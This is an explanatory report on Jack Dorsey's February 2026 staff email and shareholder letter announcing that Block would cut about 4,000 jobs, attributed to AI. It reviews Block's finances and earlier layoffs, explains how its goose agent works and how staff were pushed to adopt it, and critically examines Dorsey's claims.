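# Jack Dorsey's February 2026 letter on cutting Block's workforce because of AI

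## What was Block before the cut, and how had its workforce changed?

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the American payments company Block, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. The company was growing and profitable. Dorsey attributed the cut to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that a much smaller team using the new tools could do more and better work. He explained this in an email to staff, which he also posted on the social network X, and in a letter to investors at the front of Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Critics answered that Block had simply hired too many people. Block had also cut staff before, and Dorsey had given different reasons for those cuts.

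Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, started the company in 2009 as Square. It became Block in December 2021, and Square is now the name of one of its two main businesses. Square sells card readers, tills and software to shops, restaurants and other small firms, charges a fee on each payment and lends to some of them. Block reported in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report required of listed American companies, that more than 4.5 million such sellers took $250 billion through Square that year. The other main business, Cash App, is a phone app that people use to send each other money, spend from a debit card, take out small short-term loans and buy bitcoin. It had about 59 million active accounts in December 2025.

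Afterpay, an Australian firm that Block bought in January 2022, lets shoppers pay in instalments, usually three or four, two weeks apart. Block pays the merchant at once, less a fee, and bears the loss if the shopper does not pay. Block also has several bitcoin businesses besides the trading in Cash App. Bitkey is a device and app that lets people hold their own bitcoin without a bank or exchange, and Proto makes machines for bitcoin mining, the computing work that secures the network and earns new coins. Block also owns most of TIDAL, a music streaming service.

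Dorsey's title was for some time "Block Head", and he left much of the daily running of the company to others until the autumn of 2023, when Square's head, Alyssa Henry, left and he took over her post. One insider compared him to an absentee father who comes back and expects obedience (Hays, 2024, *Jack Dorsey’s Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal*). Amrita Ahuja, who is both chief financial officer and chief operating officer, signs the quarterly letters to investors with him. Outside shareholders have limited means of overruling them, because holders of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each, including Block executives, directors and employees, had about 53% of the votes at the end of 2025.

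### Gross profit and adjusted operating income

Block's 2025 revenue of $24.19 billion is a poor guide to its size because of how the company accounts for bitcoin sales. When a Cash App customer buys $100 of bitcoin, Block first buys the coins from a dealer or another customer, then resells them at a small markup. For accounting purposes Block is the seller rather than a broker, so it records the whole $100 as revenue and the price it paid for the coins as a cost. The bitcoin businesses brought in $8.50 billion, or 35% of the year's revenue, against costs of $8.08 billion, leaving about $420 million.

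Block therefore prefers to measure itself by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of what it sold, such as the fees it pays to card networks and the bitcoin it buys for resale. Its gross profit in 2025 was $10.36 billion, of which Cash App contributed $6.34 billion and Square $3.94 billion. The bitcoin businesses accounted for 4% of gross profit, a smaller share than they had of revenue. Gross profit rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025, while total revenue rose by only 0.3% because bitcoin revenue fell by almost $1.9 billion.

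Gross profit also has a weakness as a measure of a company that lends, because Block does not subtract bad loans from it. Block instead counts them as operating expenses, together with losses from fraud and disputed payments. These losses came to $1.34 billion in 2025, up 68% from $794 million the year before, as Cash App's loan business grew. Gross profit rose by about $1.47 billion that year, so higher losses offset more than a third of the increase.

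Block's preferred measure of profit is adjusted operating income, which is gross profit minus operating expenses, excluding restructuring charges, some legal and regulatory charges, and write-downs on businesses Block has bought. Ordinary pay in shares still counts as an expense. In 2025 adjusted operating income was $2.08 billion, or 20% of gross profit, and operating income without the adjustments was $1.71 billion. Because the adjusted measure excludes restructuring charges, salary savings from layoffs raise it but severance payments do not lower it.

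### The headcount

Block had about 3,800 employees in 2019. By the end of September 2023 its workforce had more than tripled to 13,000, a figure that Ahuja gave on an earnings call and KSDK reported in *Block, formerly Square, to cut 1,000 positions; St. Louis impact unclear*. Some of the new employees came with the acquisitions of TIDAL in 2021 and Afterpay in 2022. An investment of $100 in Block's shares at the end of 2020 was worth about $30 at the end of 2025, while $100 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had grown to $196.

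Block's workforce had shrunk by more than a fifth from its 2023 level before the February cut. Morningstar's company profile *Block Inc* listed 11,372 employees in April 2025, which is probably the count for the end of 2024. Block reported 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, 2,472 of them outside the United States.

| Year | Employees | Gross profit | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
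| 2023 | about 13,000 (September) | $7.50 billion | about $580,000 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | $8.89 billion | about $780,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 (December) | $10.36 billion | about $1.02 million |

The last column shows annual gross profit per employee, Block's preferred measure of efficiency. It rose by about three quarters in two years, partly because Block had fewer employees and partly because gross profit grew 38%. Not all of this gain should be read as people getting more done, with or without AI. Block attributed the growth in Cash App's gross profit in 2025 mainly to Borrow, its short-term loans, and a loan book can grow much faster than the staff who run it.

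### The cap and the first large cut

Dorsey began to reverse the hiring in November 2023. "The growth of our company has far outpaced the growth of our business," he told employees in a note quoted in MusicTech's *TIDAL to lay off more than 10% of its workforce*. He warned that the team would be smaller by the end of 2024, partly through performance management.

Dorsey gave investors the same diagnosis on 2 November 2023, in a letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to the American securities regulator. He said Block would keep an absolute cap of 12,000 employees until the business had clearly grown faster than the staff. The company had also set a cap in 2014, a year before it went public, and Dorsey credited that cap with improving performance and forcing people to choose which work mattered.

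The new cap was part of a wider push for profit. Block had adopted a target that investors call the Rule of 40, under which a company's growth rate and profit margin should add up to at least 40. Block measured these as gross profit growth and adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit, and Dorsey expected to reach the target in 2026. Payments Dive reported that Block's loss for the third quarter of 2023 had nearly doubled from a year earlier, to $29 million. For 2023 as a whole, Block made an operating loss of $279 million. Before the February 2026 cut, by contrast, it had made $1.71 billion of operating income.

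In the 2023 letter, Dorsey based his case for a smaller company on costs and on what he called "structural duplication and redundancy" among Block's business units. He also complained that Block had exceptional AI talent and was not using it effectively, and he wanted AI to make engineers more productive, immediately and across the company. But he did not give AI as a reason for the cap or argue that it would let Block manage with fewer engineers.

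Block cut 40 jobs at TIDAL in December 2023 and dismissed about 1,000 people in January 2024. FinTech Futures' *Jack Dorsey’s Block lays off staff across Cash App, Square* reports Dorsey's reasons for the January cuts from a memo to staff, and AI was not among them. The Cash App cuts affected the marketing, commerce and global teams, though he added that every discipline was getting leaner. Square lost marketing and creative staff. In the "foundational" department, which handled Block's core operations, he aimed to centralise work and remove layers of management. Dorsey made the cuts all at once because doing it in phases, he wrote, "didn't seem fair to the individuals or to the company".

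### From business units to a functional organisation

In July 2024 Dorsey targeted this duplication. Until then Block had six units: Square, Cash App, TIDAL, Proto, a developer platform called TBD, and the foundational team. Each unit was roughly divided into functions such as engineering, product, design, sales and marketing, according to his memo to staff, which Hays obtained (*Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg he warns*, 2024). An engineer at Square and an engineer at Cash App worked in separate hierarchies that met only near the top of the company.

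Dorsey abolished the units as lines of reporting and adopted a functional organisation, in which the whole company is arranged by kind of work. All engineers would belong to one engineering department, all designers to one design department, and each department would have a single leader. For example, Nick Molnar, a co-founder of Afterpay, took charge of sales for every Block product. Dorsey wrote that the change would solve problems of "collaboration, craft and flexibility" and take Block back to the way it had started. He warned that it might feel disruptive, but he did not announce job cuts with it.

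Dorsey described the duplication in terms of teams, not particular jobs. His 2023 letter placed some of the overlap in the departments under Ahuja and some inside the business units. Judging by the old structure, the duplicates may have included parallel managers of engineering, design, product, sales and marketing, and specialists in different units who did similar work for different products. The overlap would have been much easier to see once those people sat in one department under one leader. Neither Dorsey nor Ahuja put a number on it, so there is no way to tell how many of the jobs Block later cut were duplicates.

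By February 2025 Dorsey regarded most of the change as complete. In the letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2025), he told investors that the functional model would speed up product delivery, connect Square more closely with Cash App and let people master their disciplines. Duplication evidently remained, because a year later Block's annual report for 2025 still listed centralising teams "to reduce duplication" among the company's ways of becoming more efficient. The same list included AI automation, performance management and a narrower choice of projects.

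### Further cuts, from late 2024 to February 2026

More layoffs followed within months of the reorganisation. In the last week of October 2024 Block laid off scores of people at TIDAL and, as Hays reported, abolished every product management and product marketing role there. Dorsey told the staff that the company needed to "build like a startup again". Block planned further cuts for November and December at TIDAL, TBD and elsewhere, and soon decided to wind TBD down. Part of the reason was that Block was giving up on some products and moving its money to others, chiefly the bitcoin mining business and Bitkey.

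In March 2025 Block dismissed another 931 people, about 8% of its workforce. Dorsey told employees that the reasons were strategy, performance and a flatter hierarchy, and he expressly denied that he was replacing people with AI. AI tools improved a great deal in the eleven months before the February 2026 cut, so this denial does not show that his later explanation was false. But it does mean that Block was making cuts of this size on other grounds when Dorsey was already enthusiastic about AI and the company was using its own AI agent, goose.

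Block began an efficiency drive in 2023. In its accounts, it reported severance and related expenses from the drive of $26.8 million in 2024 and $78.6 million in 2025.

The last round of cuts before the one announced in late February was still under way at the start of that month. On 7 February 2026, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, that Block was telling hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Unnamed sources put up to 10% of the workforce at risk. The article attributed the cuts to the overhaul that began in 2024 and to Block's efforts to bring Cash App and Square together. It mentioned AI only as a product, goose, which Block was trying to expand along with Proto. Ten per cent would have been about 1,000 people, roughly a quarter of the departures Dorsey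 announced nineteen days later.

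## How did Block push its employees to use AI before the cut?

By February 2026 Block had spent about two years trying to get AI into every department. Its main tool was goose, an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions to finish a task. On its own, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can only take in and produce text. Dhanji Prasanna, Block's chief technology officer, compared it to a brain in a jar and said goose gave it arms and legs. He said this on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, to a friendly audience, since one of the two hosts, Roelof Botha, sat on Block's board.

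Goose has no language model of its own. Employees could connect it to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to a free one that ran on their laptops, and could switch models in the middle of a conversation.

### How goose works

An employee types a request into a desktop window or, as engineers tend to prefer, a command line. goose's own documentation describes what happens next as a loop. Prasanna's example was a request for a report on how marketing had done in the third quarter, which would go roughly like this:

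1. Goose sends the request to the language model, together with a list of the tools it has available, such as one for searching a database and one for creating a document.
2. The model cannot use any of these tools directly. It replies with a short, structured message that names a tool and says what to do with it, in this case perhaps to fetch the quarter's marketing figures from Snowflake, a data storage service.
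3. Goose runs the search and sends the figures back to the model.
4. The model uses them to choose the next action, such as running a small program that draws charts. Goose carries that out and returns the result, and the loop repeats for as long as the model asks for more actions.
5. The model sends a final reply. The employee now has a report as a PDF or Google Doc, which goose can also email to colleagues.

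If an action fails, goose returns the error message to the model, which can then try something else. Goose also shortens or deletes old material, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and its provider usually charges by the amount. Prasanna said each turn took two to three minutes on average.

Goose can fix a bug with the same loop, using tools that read files, change code and run tests. By November 2025 an engineer at Block could tag a bug report and get back a diagnosis and a proposed code change, with almost no human involvement. Another version, Headless goose, automatically tried to fix security holes when the security team reported them. A person still had to read and approve each fix before it went into live software.

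Goose connects to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose development Anthropic led and to which Block contributed early. MCP lets a program such as Google Drive use one connector for every compatible AI agent, so programmers don't have to write a separate one for each agent. The connector lists the program's functions as tools with descriptions, such as a tool that searches documents in Google Drive. When the model calls that tool, goose passes the request to the connector and gets the result back in a form the model can read.

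What goose can do therefore depends on what someone has connected it to. By November 2025, Block had connected it to about 150 services. Two of goose's builders, Jackie Brosamer and Brad Axen, said in Gradient Flow's *Can a single agent automate 90% of your code fixes?* that a typical session had 40 to 50 connectors, which together provided hundreds of tools. They were working on ways to help the model select the right tools from so many.

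Giving a program this much access to a payments company's systems is risky. Goose has the same permissions as the person using it, so a salesperson's copy cannot open financial records that the salesperson cannot open. When the company released goose, it promised that the program would always ask before changing anything. Prasanna later described a choice of settings, from approving every step to letting goose run unsupervised. One engineer on the goose team let it watch everything he did, including his messages and video calls. A few hours after discussing a feature idea with a colleague, he found that goose had tried to build the feature and submitted the code for review.

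### From side project to company tool

Before he became technology chief, Prasanna sent Dorsey a long email arguing that Block was well behind on AI and needed to invest in it centrally. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Block is becoming the most AI-native enterprise in the world* calls the email an "AI manifesto". Prasanna advised Dorsey to hire someone else to lead the change, but Dorsey flew to Sydney, talked it over with him for two days and gave him the job.

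Prasanna began by funding about eight small projects, each with two to five engineers. Axen was already working on the idea for goose, and Prasanna gave him a team of six or seven people. Accounts of when goose started differ somewhat. Dorsey said in November 2025 that it had begun about two years earlier as a very small project for engineers. Goose's builders counted about nine months of internal development before the public release, which points to the spring of 2024. Ahuja said in March 2026 that staff had been using it in earnest for about 18 months (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). These accounts are consistent if goose was an experiment in late 2023, a proper project by spring 2024 and a working tool by that autumn.

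Block released goose as open source on 28 January 2025. The tasks Block (2025) hoped to speed up were all engineering work, such as navigating a large codebase, writing routine code, running tests and documenting systems. The code has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *goose*).

Block used the same version internally that it gave away, adding only the connections for login and security that its own systems required. Any other company could therefore have had much the same agent, running on the same commercial models, from early 2025. If goose gave Block an advantage, it came from how thoroughly Block had connected the tool to its own systems and how many employees used it. (It later added other tools, including the agent Builderbot, which a16z's *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026) mentions, and Buzz, a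 workspace for people and agents that Constantin (2026), in *Jack Dorsey’s Block takes on Slack with Buzz*, described.)

The 2024 reorganisation made a company-wide campaign easier. Prasanna said the old structure had kept the business units from sharing much of their value with one another. Once all engineers were in one department, management could set one policy for them and treat every product and office system as something an agent might operate. Dorsey gave other reasons for the change at the time, so the link with AI may have become clearer to Block's leaders later.

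### How management pressed for adoption

Block began by making AI tools easy to get. It installed goose on every new laptop, and when new users chatted with it, goose suggested things it could do, such as attempting a change to the code under discussion. Block also paid for licences to rival AI tools and let employees choose among them. Prasanna reasoned that if goose could not compete with those tools, it was not doing its job. Employees could save a successful sequence of steps as a "recipe" and share it with teammates. Dorsey set an example by using goose to build the first version of Bitchat, a Bluetooth messaging app.

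By late 2025, management had made clear that using AI was part of the job. At Block's investor day on 19 November, Arnaud Weber, who had taken over engineering that summer, said that automating Block had been "our top priority for 2025" and would stay among the top priorities through at least 2026. He described an effort to automate every function, from human resources to legal work. According to Block's (2025) transcript, he also said that "everyone at the company is expected to build what they need" or contribute to the main products.

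In the third quarter of 2025, Block had introduced a second tool, g2, that made this expectation more realistic for people who could not program. An employee describes an application in ordinary language, and g2 creates it as a tile on the screen that keeps running in the background. Before g2, Weber said, other departments had to explain what they needed and wait for engineers to build it. Prasanna had been surprised to see sales and finance staff making their own dashboards. Employees were thus already using the tools to build some things they would otherwise have requested from engineers, though mostly small internal applications.

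Weber also said that Block had started several programmes to encourage effective use of AI and had added it to the engineers' job ladder and interview criteria. A job ladder describes what a company expects of employees at each level, and managers commonly use it to decide ratings and promotions. The transcript, which has many errors, gives the new criterion as "AI frequency", but Weber probably said "AI fluency", which would reward engineers for using AI well rather than often. Under either criterion, an engineer who ignored the tools now had reason to worry about promotion.

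It is harder to establish how much AI use counted in performance reviews. In the same talk, Weber mentioned "rigorous performance management" as a way of making engineering teams faster, but he did not say that low use of AI would lead to a poor rating. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the reviews had serious consequences, since Block had often tied its earlier job cuts to annual performance, as in the early February round that Mascarenhas and Mason reported. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that it was unsafe to be seen avoiding AI, but there is no good evidence that Block dismissed anyone for that reason.

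### What Dorsey told investors in November 2025

On Block's third-quarter earnings call on 6 November 2025, a Bank of America analyst asked Dorsey whether AI would mainly cut Block's costs or help it grow. "I would see it as both," Dorsey replied, according to AlphaStreet's *Block Inc (XYZ) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He added, "Our goal is to automate our company as much as possible." He wanted to remove mundane tasks so that people could do more creative work and release products faster, but he also expected AI to reduce costs, "especially at the company level".

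Pay is a large cost at a software company, so an attentive employee might have taken this as a warning. But Dorsey did not mention job cuts, and other statements from Block were more reassuring. In March he had denied that he was replacing people with AI. Goose's builders said that it would augment engineers rather than replace them, and that engineers would move on to higher-level problems. Earlier in the same November call, less than four months before the February cut, Molnar, the head of sales, had said that Block had a huge amount of room to add salespeople. Block was open about wanting to automate work, but it told its staff that the time saved would go into better work.

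### How many people used it, and how much time did it save?

Dorsey also said on that call that "nearly every single person in the company" used goose. This was probably an exaggeration. Earlier in 2025, goose's builders had put weekly use at about 5,000 people, a little under half of the workforce. Use may have grown quickly after that, but less than two weeks after Dorsey's remark, Weber said only that more than 75% of employees were using AI tools, a figure not limited to goose. Dorsey went on to say that nearly every role had "touched" goose and saved some time with it. That weaker claim is easier to believe, because it could be true even if many employees rarely used goose.

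Management cared more about time saved. Each week Block estimated the share of manual hours that goose was saving, with a target of 25% by the end of 2025. At the investor day, Weber announced that Block had reached a 25% reduction through AI tools in general. Prasanna said engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week with goose, or 20% to 25% of a 40-hour week.

The 25% figure warrants caution. Prasanna called it a complicated metric that combined several qualitative and quantitative signals, and Block has not explained how it weighted them. At least some of the evidence came from employees' accounts of their own work, and people who know that their managers want to see savings may overestimate them. It is also unclear which hours Block counted as manual. If it meant all working hours, the rest of the company would have had to save about as much time as the engineers, who had used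 goose the longest and for whom Block first built it. If it meant only routine tasks, the saving in total working time was smaller than 25%.

Even if the figure is taken at face value, saving a quarter of everyone's time would free the equivalent of only about 2,500 employees out of 10,000, provided that the savings could be pooled and the freed hours put to use. That is well short of the more than 4,000 departures Block later announced. Its leaders would say that the tools had improved in the meantime, and Ahuja cited a 40% rise in code per engineer since September.

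Prasanna's own account in 2025 was more modest than the headline numbers. He said goose worked well for dashboards, reports and other small applications, and wrote most of its own code. But much of Block's software was old, complicated and very large, and there goose produced about 30% to 40% of the most enthusiastic engineers' code. Models often failed to understand Block's private frameworks because their training data contained nothing about those frameworks. People were still better at designing whole systems and at predicting what would happen when several processes ran at once. Many engineers, he said, were still getting used to having AI write their code.

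Goose's builders also admitted that it sometimes recommended software libraries that did not exist. They said the most successful users started a new session instead of arguing with it, because several attempts by goose still took less time than writing the code by hand. They sensibly advised people to give it tasks with an objective check, such as code that must pass a test, but a lot of the work at a company like Block has no such check.

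### What employees said

Most employees who described this period in the press did so after the February cut, and several had just lost their jobs. Before the announcement, workers were optimistic as they adopted the tools, though some worried that AI would replace them, according to Briefly's summary of Business Insider's reporting. Those worries were reasonable given what Dorsey and Weber were telling investors.

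Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who had been at Block for nearly four years, said he had seen AI "automating tasks away". He had a hunch that Block would eventually cut people because of it, but did not expect it so soon. His account appears in Briefly's *I'm a data analyst who survived 3 rounds of layoffs at Block*, also a summary of a Business Insider piece. It deserves some weight because a man who has just lost his job has little reason to support his former employer's explanation. Data analysis is also the kind of work that Prasanna used to show what goose could do, as with the marketing report. But Ureña-Valdes was talking about tasks, and an analyst whose charts now take minutes may still have to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when the data are wrong.

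Skill with AI did not protect every employee from the layoff. Tangermann's *A Machine Learning Engineer Thought He Was Safe From AI Layoffs* describes a former Block engineer who worked in AI and said the layoff had blindsided him.

Estrada (2026) reported in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* that Block had hired Debbie O'Brien only weeks before the cut to help developers adopt AI agents and MCP. She was a senior developer relations engineer, based in Mallorca, and had come to Block after being laid off by Microsoft. People with that title often work with programmers outside the company, so she may not have been mainly training Block's own staff. She worked on goose and spoke well of it even after losing her job. She said her team was "on the bleeding edge" and was quickly producing tools that could, for example, generate release notes and videos in minutes.

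AI seems unlikely to have taken over O'Brien's tasks, since her job was to get more people to use it. Her dismissal fits better with a decision to shrink the whole company, including teams that management considered important. She was in a training session on 26 February when a manager ended the call and told everyone to check their email. She found Dorsey's message to all staff but nothing about her own job, while colleagues were writing on Slack that they had been cut. Her termination papers arrived at about half past midnight.

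## What did Dorsey tell employees and shareholders?

The message O'Brien found was one of two texts in which Dorsey explained the cut on 26 February 2026, and people who refer to his "letter" may mean either. The first was an email to all staff, which he also posted on X as jack. The second was addressed to investors and fills the first two pages of the shareholder letter that Block published with its results that afternoon. The remaining pages contain business news, accounts and the company's financial forecasts, which investors call guidance.

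Dorsey made much the same argument in the staff email and the shareholder letter, but each of the best-known phrases comes from only one of them. He told employees that Block was not in trouble, and he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". He told shareholders that the tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week", that most companies were late to realise what this meant, and that a majority would soon make similar changes. The staff email contains no prediction about other companies, and the two-page shareholder letter doesn't mention severance or flatter teams.

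News coverage sometimes blurred the two texts. *Block lays off nearly half its staff because of AI* (Maruf, 2026), a CNN report, attributed each quotation to the right text. But *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the shareholder letter and then added that Dorsey had also posted his comments on X, which makes the two sound like one document. *Block & Tackle* (Malik, 2026), a critique of both texts by the writer and investor Om Malik, attributed to Dorsey the formula "100 people + AI = 1,000 people", which is in neither.

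Dorsey wrote of "intelligence tools", or simply "intelligence", and neither text contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Readers almost certainly understood what he meant, and the guidance pages of the shareholder letter use "AI" freely. But his term is broad enough to cover goose, the commercial language models behind it and anything else Block had bought or built, and he did not say which of these had made the difference.

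The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) noticed that Dorsey wrote to employees entirely in lower case and to shareholders with ordinary capitals, and took this as a sign of whom he respected. But Dorsey may just write this way whenever he is being informal. His follow-up post on X about the cut, quoted in Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*, was also in lower case.

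### The staff email

Dorsey began by saying that over 4,000 employees were "being asked to leave or entering into consultation". Those entering consultation were probably employees abroad, since many countries require companies to consult workers or their representatives before large layoffs. Dorsey described the reduction as "nearly half", though it was a little over 41% of the headcount at the end of 2025.

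He gave the severance terms before the reasons, explaining that he wanted people to know them first. An employee who lost their job in the United States would receive:

- 20 weeks' salary, plus one week for each year of service
- any shares due to vest by the end of May
- six months of health care
- their company devices
- $5,000 to spend on whatever would help

Someone with five years at Block would therefore get 25 weeks' salary. Shares promised to an employee usually become theirs in instalments, which is called vesting. Vesting stopped after about three months, while the salary payments covered nearly five months or more. People who received much of their pay in shares would probably earn less than usual during those months. Employees outside the United States would get similar support, with details depending on local rules.

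Dorsey later called the terms generous by market standards. He told Wired that he had wanted to act from a position of strength, so that Block would not have to offer people less under pressure (quoted by Landymore, in *Jack Dorsey Defends Wearing “Love” Hat While Firing 4,000 Employees*). This is a reasonable argument for acting while the company was profitable, if the cut would have been necessary eventually.

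Dorsey promised that everyone would hear the same day whether they were leaving, entering consultation or staying. O'Brien found her termination papers in Mallorca that night, at about 3:30 p.m. in California, so Block kept the promise in her case by Pacific time. Estrada reported that O'Brien had by then spent hours not knowing whether she had a job.

Dorsey then explained why he was making the cuts. He wrote that Block's business was strong, with gross profit growing, more customers served and profitability improving. But he said the company was "already seeing" AI tools and smaller, flatter teams make possible a new way of working, and that this was accelerating rapidly. He gave no example of a team that had worked this way or a task that now needed fewer people.

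#### One cut instead of several

Dorsey wrote that he could cut gradually over months or years as the change played out, or "be honest about where we are and act on it now". He chose the second, arguing that repeated rounds of cuts destroy morale and focus, and weaken the trust of customers and shareholders. He added that a smaller company would have room to grow on its own terms instead of constantly reacting to market pressures.

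Dorsey had given a similar reason for making the January 2024 cuts all at once, but several more rounds had followed. He did not promise in the staff email that the February 2026 cuts would be the last, and Block told employees of further job losses in November 2026.

In comparing the two options, Dorsey also assumed that both led "toward the same outcome". If he already knew that Block needed just under 6,000 people, cutting slowly would only have prolonged the distress. But if nobody could yet tell how much work AI would take over, cutting slowly had an advantage he did not mention. Management could have watched what happened after each step and stopped when the work began to suffer, since it is much harder to rehire thousands of people than to keep them for another six months.

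A third option was to keep the staff and use the time AI saved to build more products, which is roughly what Block's management had led employees to expect in 2025. Dorsey may have had good reasons for rejecting this. More engineers do not always produce more useful software, and he had complained for years about slow decisions and duplicated teams. But he did not discuss this option with the people whose jobs depended on it.

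#### The review and the risk

Dorsey acknowledged that a decision of this size carried risk, but he thought doing nothing did too. He wrote that Block's leaders had done "a full review" of the roles they needed to grow the business reliably, and had tested the results from several angles. He accepted that they might have misjudged some roles and said they had left some flexibility to correct mistakes, but he didn't explain whether that meant spare staff, money for rehiring or something else.

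He described the review in more detail weeks later on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Long Strange Trip*, which Fortune (2026) quoted. Dorsey and his colleagues asked how many people they would need if they built the company that day with the latest AI tools. They worked through three questions:

1. What is the smallest number of people who could keep Block's services running all the time?
2. What is the smallest number who could keep it fully compliant with its regulators?
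3. What is the smallest number who could deliver the growth promised to investors and also rebuild the company around AI?

They arrived at a reduction of about 40%. This method is more serious than picking a savings target and dividing it among departments, but some of the three questions were much harder to answer with confidence than others. Block knew from years of experience what it took to run its payment systems and satisfy regulators, although even there the answer depended on how much work the new tools could be trusted to do. The third question required a guess about how productive people would become in a company that did not exist yet. Because Block was estimating a minimum each time, any error was likely to leave it with too few people, so the unexplained flexibility is important.

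#### The farewell

Dorsey did not want people simply to vanish from Slack and email, so he wrote that both would stay open "through thursday evening (pacific)" for colleagues to say goodbye and share whatever they wished. This was kinder than locking people out at once, but 26 February was itself a Thursday, so they had only hours. He also invited everyone to a live video session at 3:35 p.m. Pacific time, about an hour and a half after the scheduled start of the investors' call. He said he would rather the process feel "awkward and human than efficient and cold".

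Tech Brew's *The headcount hard reset* (2026) reports that Dorsey wore a hat with the word LOVE on it to the meeting with employees. The hat angered at least one employee, according to Landymore. Dorsey told Wired that he had wanted to approach the whole situation with love, and that the meeting had let employees show him their emotions and tell him what they thought.

Dorsey wrote to those leaving that he was grateful and sorry, that they had built Block into what it was, and that the decision did not reflect what they had contributed. Earlier in February, however, he had told a company meeting that "a sizable portion of our population have been phoning it in", according to Malik. Both statements could be sincere if Dorsey chose which roles to cut without considering how well people did them. But an employee who had heard the earlier remark would have found the letter's assurance hard to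 believe, especially after that month's performance reviews.

In the last paragraph, Dorsey addressed the employees who were staying. He took responsibility for the decision and asked them to help him build a company with "intelligence at the core of everything we do". He said customers would eventually be able to create their own features out of Block's services, and promised to send another note the next day.

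### The shareholder letter

Dorsey opened his letter to investors with the same headcount figures and then described 2025 as a strong year. He wrote that gross profit growth had "more than doubled" between the first quarter and the fourth, meaning that the year-over-year growth rate rose from 9% to 24%. Block had also passed the Rule of 40 in the fourth quarter, with growth of 24% and an adjusted operating margin of 20%. He mentioned growth in Cash App's network, lending, the first sales of bitcoin mining machines, larger share buybacks and the best year yet for payments from new Square sellers.

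The tables later in the document support these statements, but they also make the year look less uniformly strong. The comparison looks better because the first quarter was weak. Gross profit grew slightly more slowly in 2025 as a whole than in 2024. In the fourth quarter, Cash App's gross profit rose 33% from a year earlier, while Square's rose only 7%, down from 12% growth in the same quarter of 2024.

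Dorsey wrote that these results were only beginning to reflect how much faster Block had become at developing products. He asked why the company should change how it operated if it was doing so well, and answered with what he called the "core thesis", that AI tools "have changed what it means to build and run a company". He argued that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could do more and better work, and that the tools were improving at an increasing rate.

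In the staff email, Dorsey used almost the same words about building and running a company but described the cause differently. He told employees that the new way of working came from AI tools together with smaller, flatter teams, whereas he told shareholders that the tools had brought about the change and that a smaller team could now do the work. The difference affects what his experience at Block could prove, because small teams with few managers may work faster even without AI, since fewer people have to agree on each decision. If Block saw teams speed up after it gave them new tools and also made them smaller, it would have to separate the two effects before it could attribute the improvement to the tools.

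He also told shareholders about "the tools we're building", but told employees about tools that Block was "creating and using". The staff version is more accurate, because Block built Goose but relied on other companies' language models to run it, and much of the improvement Dorsey described came from those models.

#### The forecast about other companies

"I think most companies are late," Dorsey wrote. He believed a majority would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes" within the next year, and he would rather Block make them honestly and on its own terms than be forced into them.

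This gives the forecast a date, 26 February 2027, but little else that anyone could measure. Dorsey did not say which companies he was counting. Most firms are very small, and a café with six employees has no layers of management to remove. He did not define "similar" either. It could mean dismissing two fifths of the staff or reorganising around AI with few job losses. Many readers thought he was predicting mass layoffs, which is natural because the letter announced one, but his words are also consistent with few job losses.

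Dorsey also used the forecast to argue for acting immediately. If competitors were about to become much leaner, Block would have to match their costs and speed, and waiting would only mean cutting under pressure. There was less reason to hurry if most competitors were not about to change in this way. Dorsey gave shareholders no survey, example or competitor's plan to help them judge whether the forecast was likely to be right.

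#### Intelligence, focus and speed

Dorsey insisted that the change was not only about efficiency. He wrote that the shopkeepers and individuals who used Block would also feel the economic effects of AI, and that Block's job was to help them through it. He did not say what those effects would be. Cash App depends heavily on people who live from one pay cheque to the next, so the wave of layoffs he predicted could presumably hurt its customers and their ability to repay loans.

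Dorsey's plan had three parts. The first was to put AI at the centre of how Block made decisions, managed risk, built products and served customers. The second was "extreme focus" on four things: basic services for customers, the interfaces that delivered them, software that offered customers help before they asked, and an AI model that would coordinate the company's own operations. Block already had an early example of software that offers help unasked in Moneybot, a Cash App assistant that suggests questions about a user's finances. The third was speed. Dorsey wrote that a company of Block's new size had "no excuse for being slow" and that it would decide, release products and learn faster.

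He ended by telling shareholders that Block would be significantly more valuable as a smaller, faster company built around AI. This was the point that mattered most to them, and he didn't make it in his email to staff.

Later in the guidance pages, Block connected AI and jobs more directly, describing an opportunity to move faster with small, talented teams "using AI to automate more work". Maruf attributed the line to Ahuja and considered it plainer than Dorsey's own explanation. It is, because Dorsey had written about what smaller teams could achieve and had avoided the word "automate". In the same pages, Block repeated his argument for one decisive cut over a series of tentative ones.

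### Facts, causal claims, forecasts and promises

Dorsey moved quickly between reporting what had happened at Block, explaining it and predicting what would come next. Each kind of claim needs a different kind of support, and the two texts provide much more for some than for others.

| Kind of claim | What Dorsey or Block said | Where | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Gross profit, customer numbers and profitability are rising | Staff email; the shareholder letter has the figures | Quarterly accounts in the shareholder letter |
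| Fact | Leaders reviewed which roles Block needs | Staff email | Dorsey's word |
| Cause | AI tools let a much smaller team do more, and better | Shareholder letter; similar claim in staff email | "Already seeing it"; no measurements |
| Cause | Repeated cuts damage morale, focus and trust | Staff email | None |
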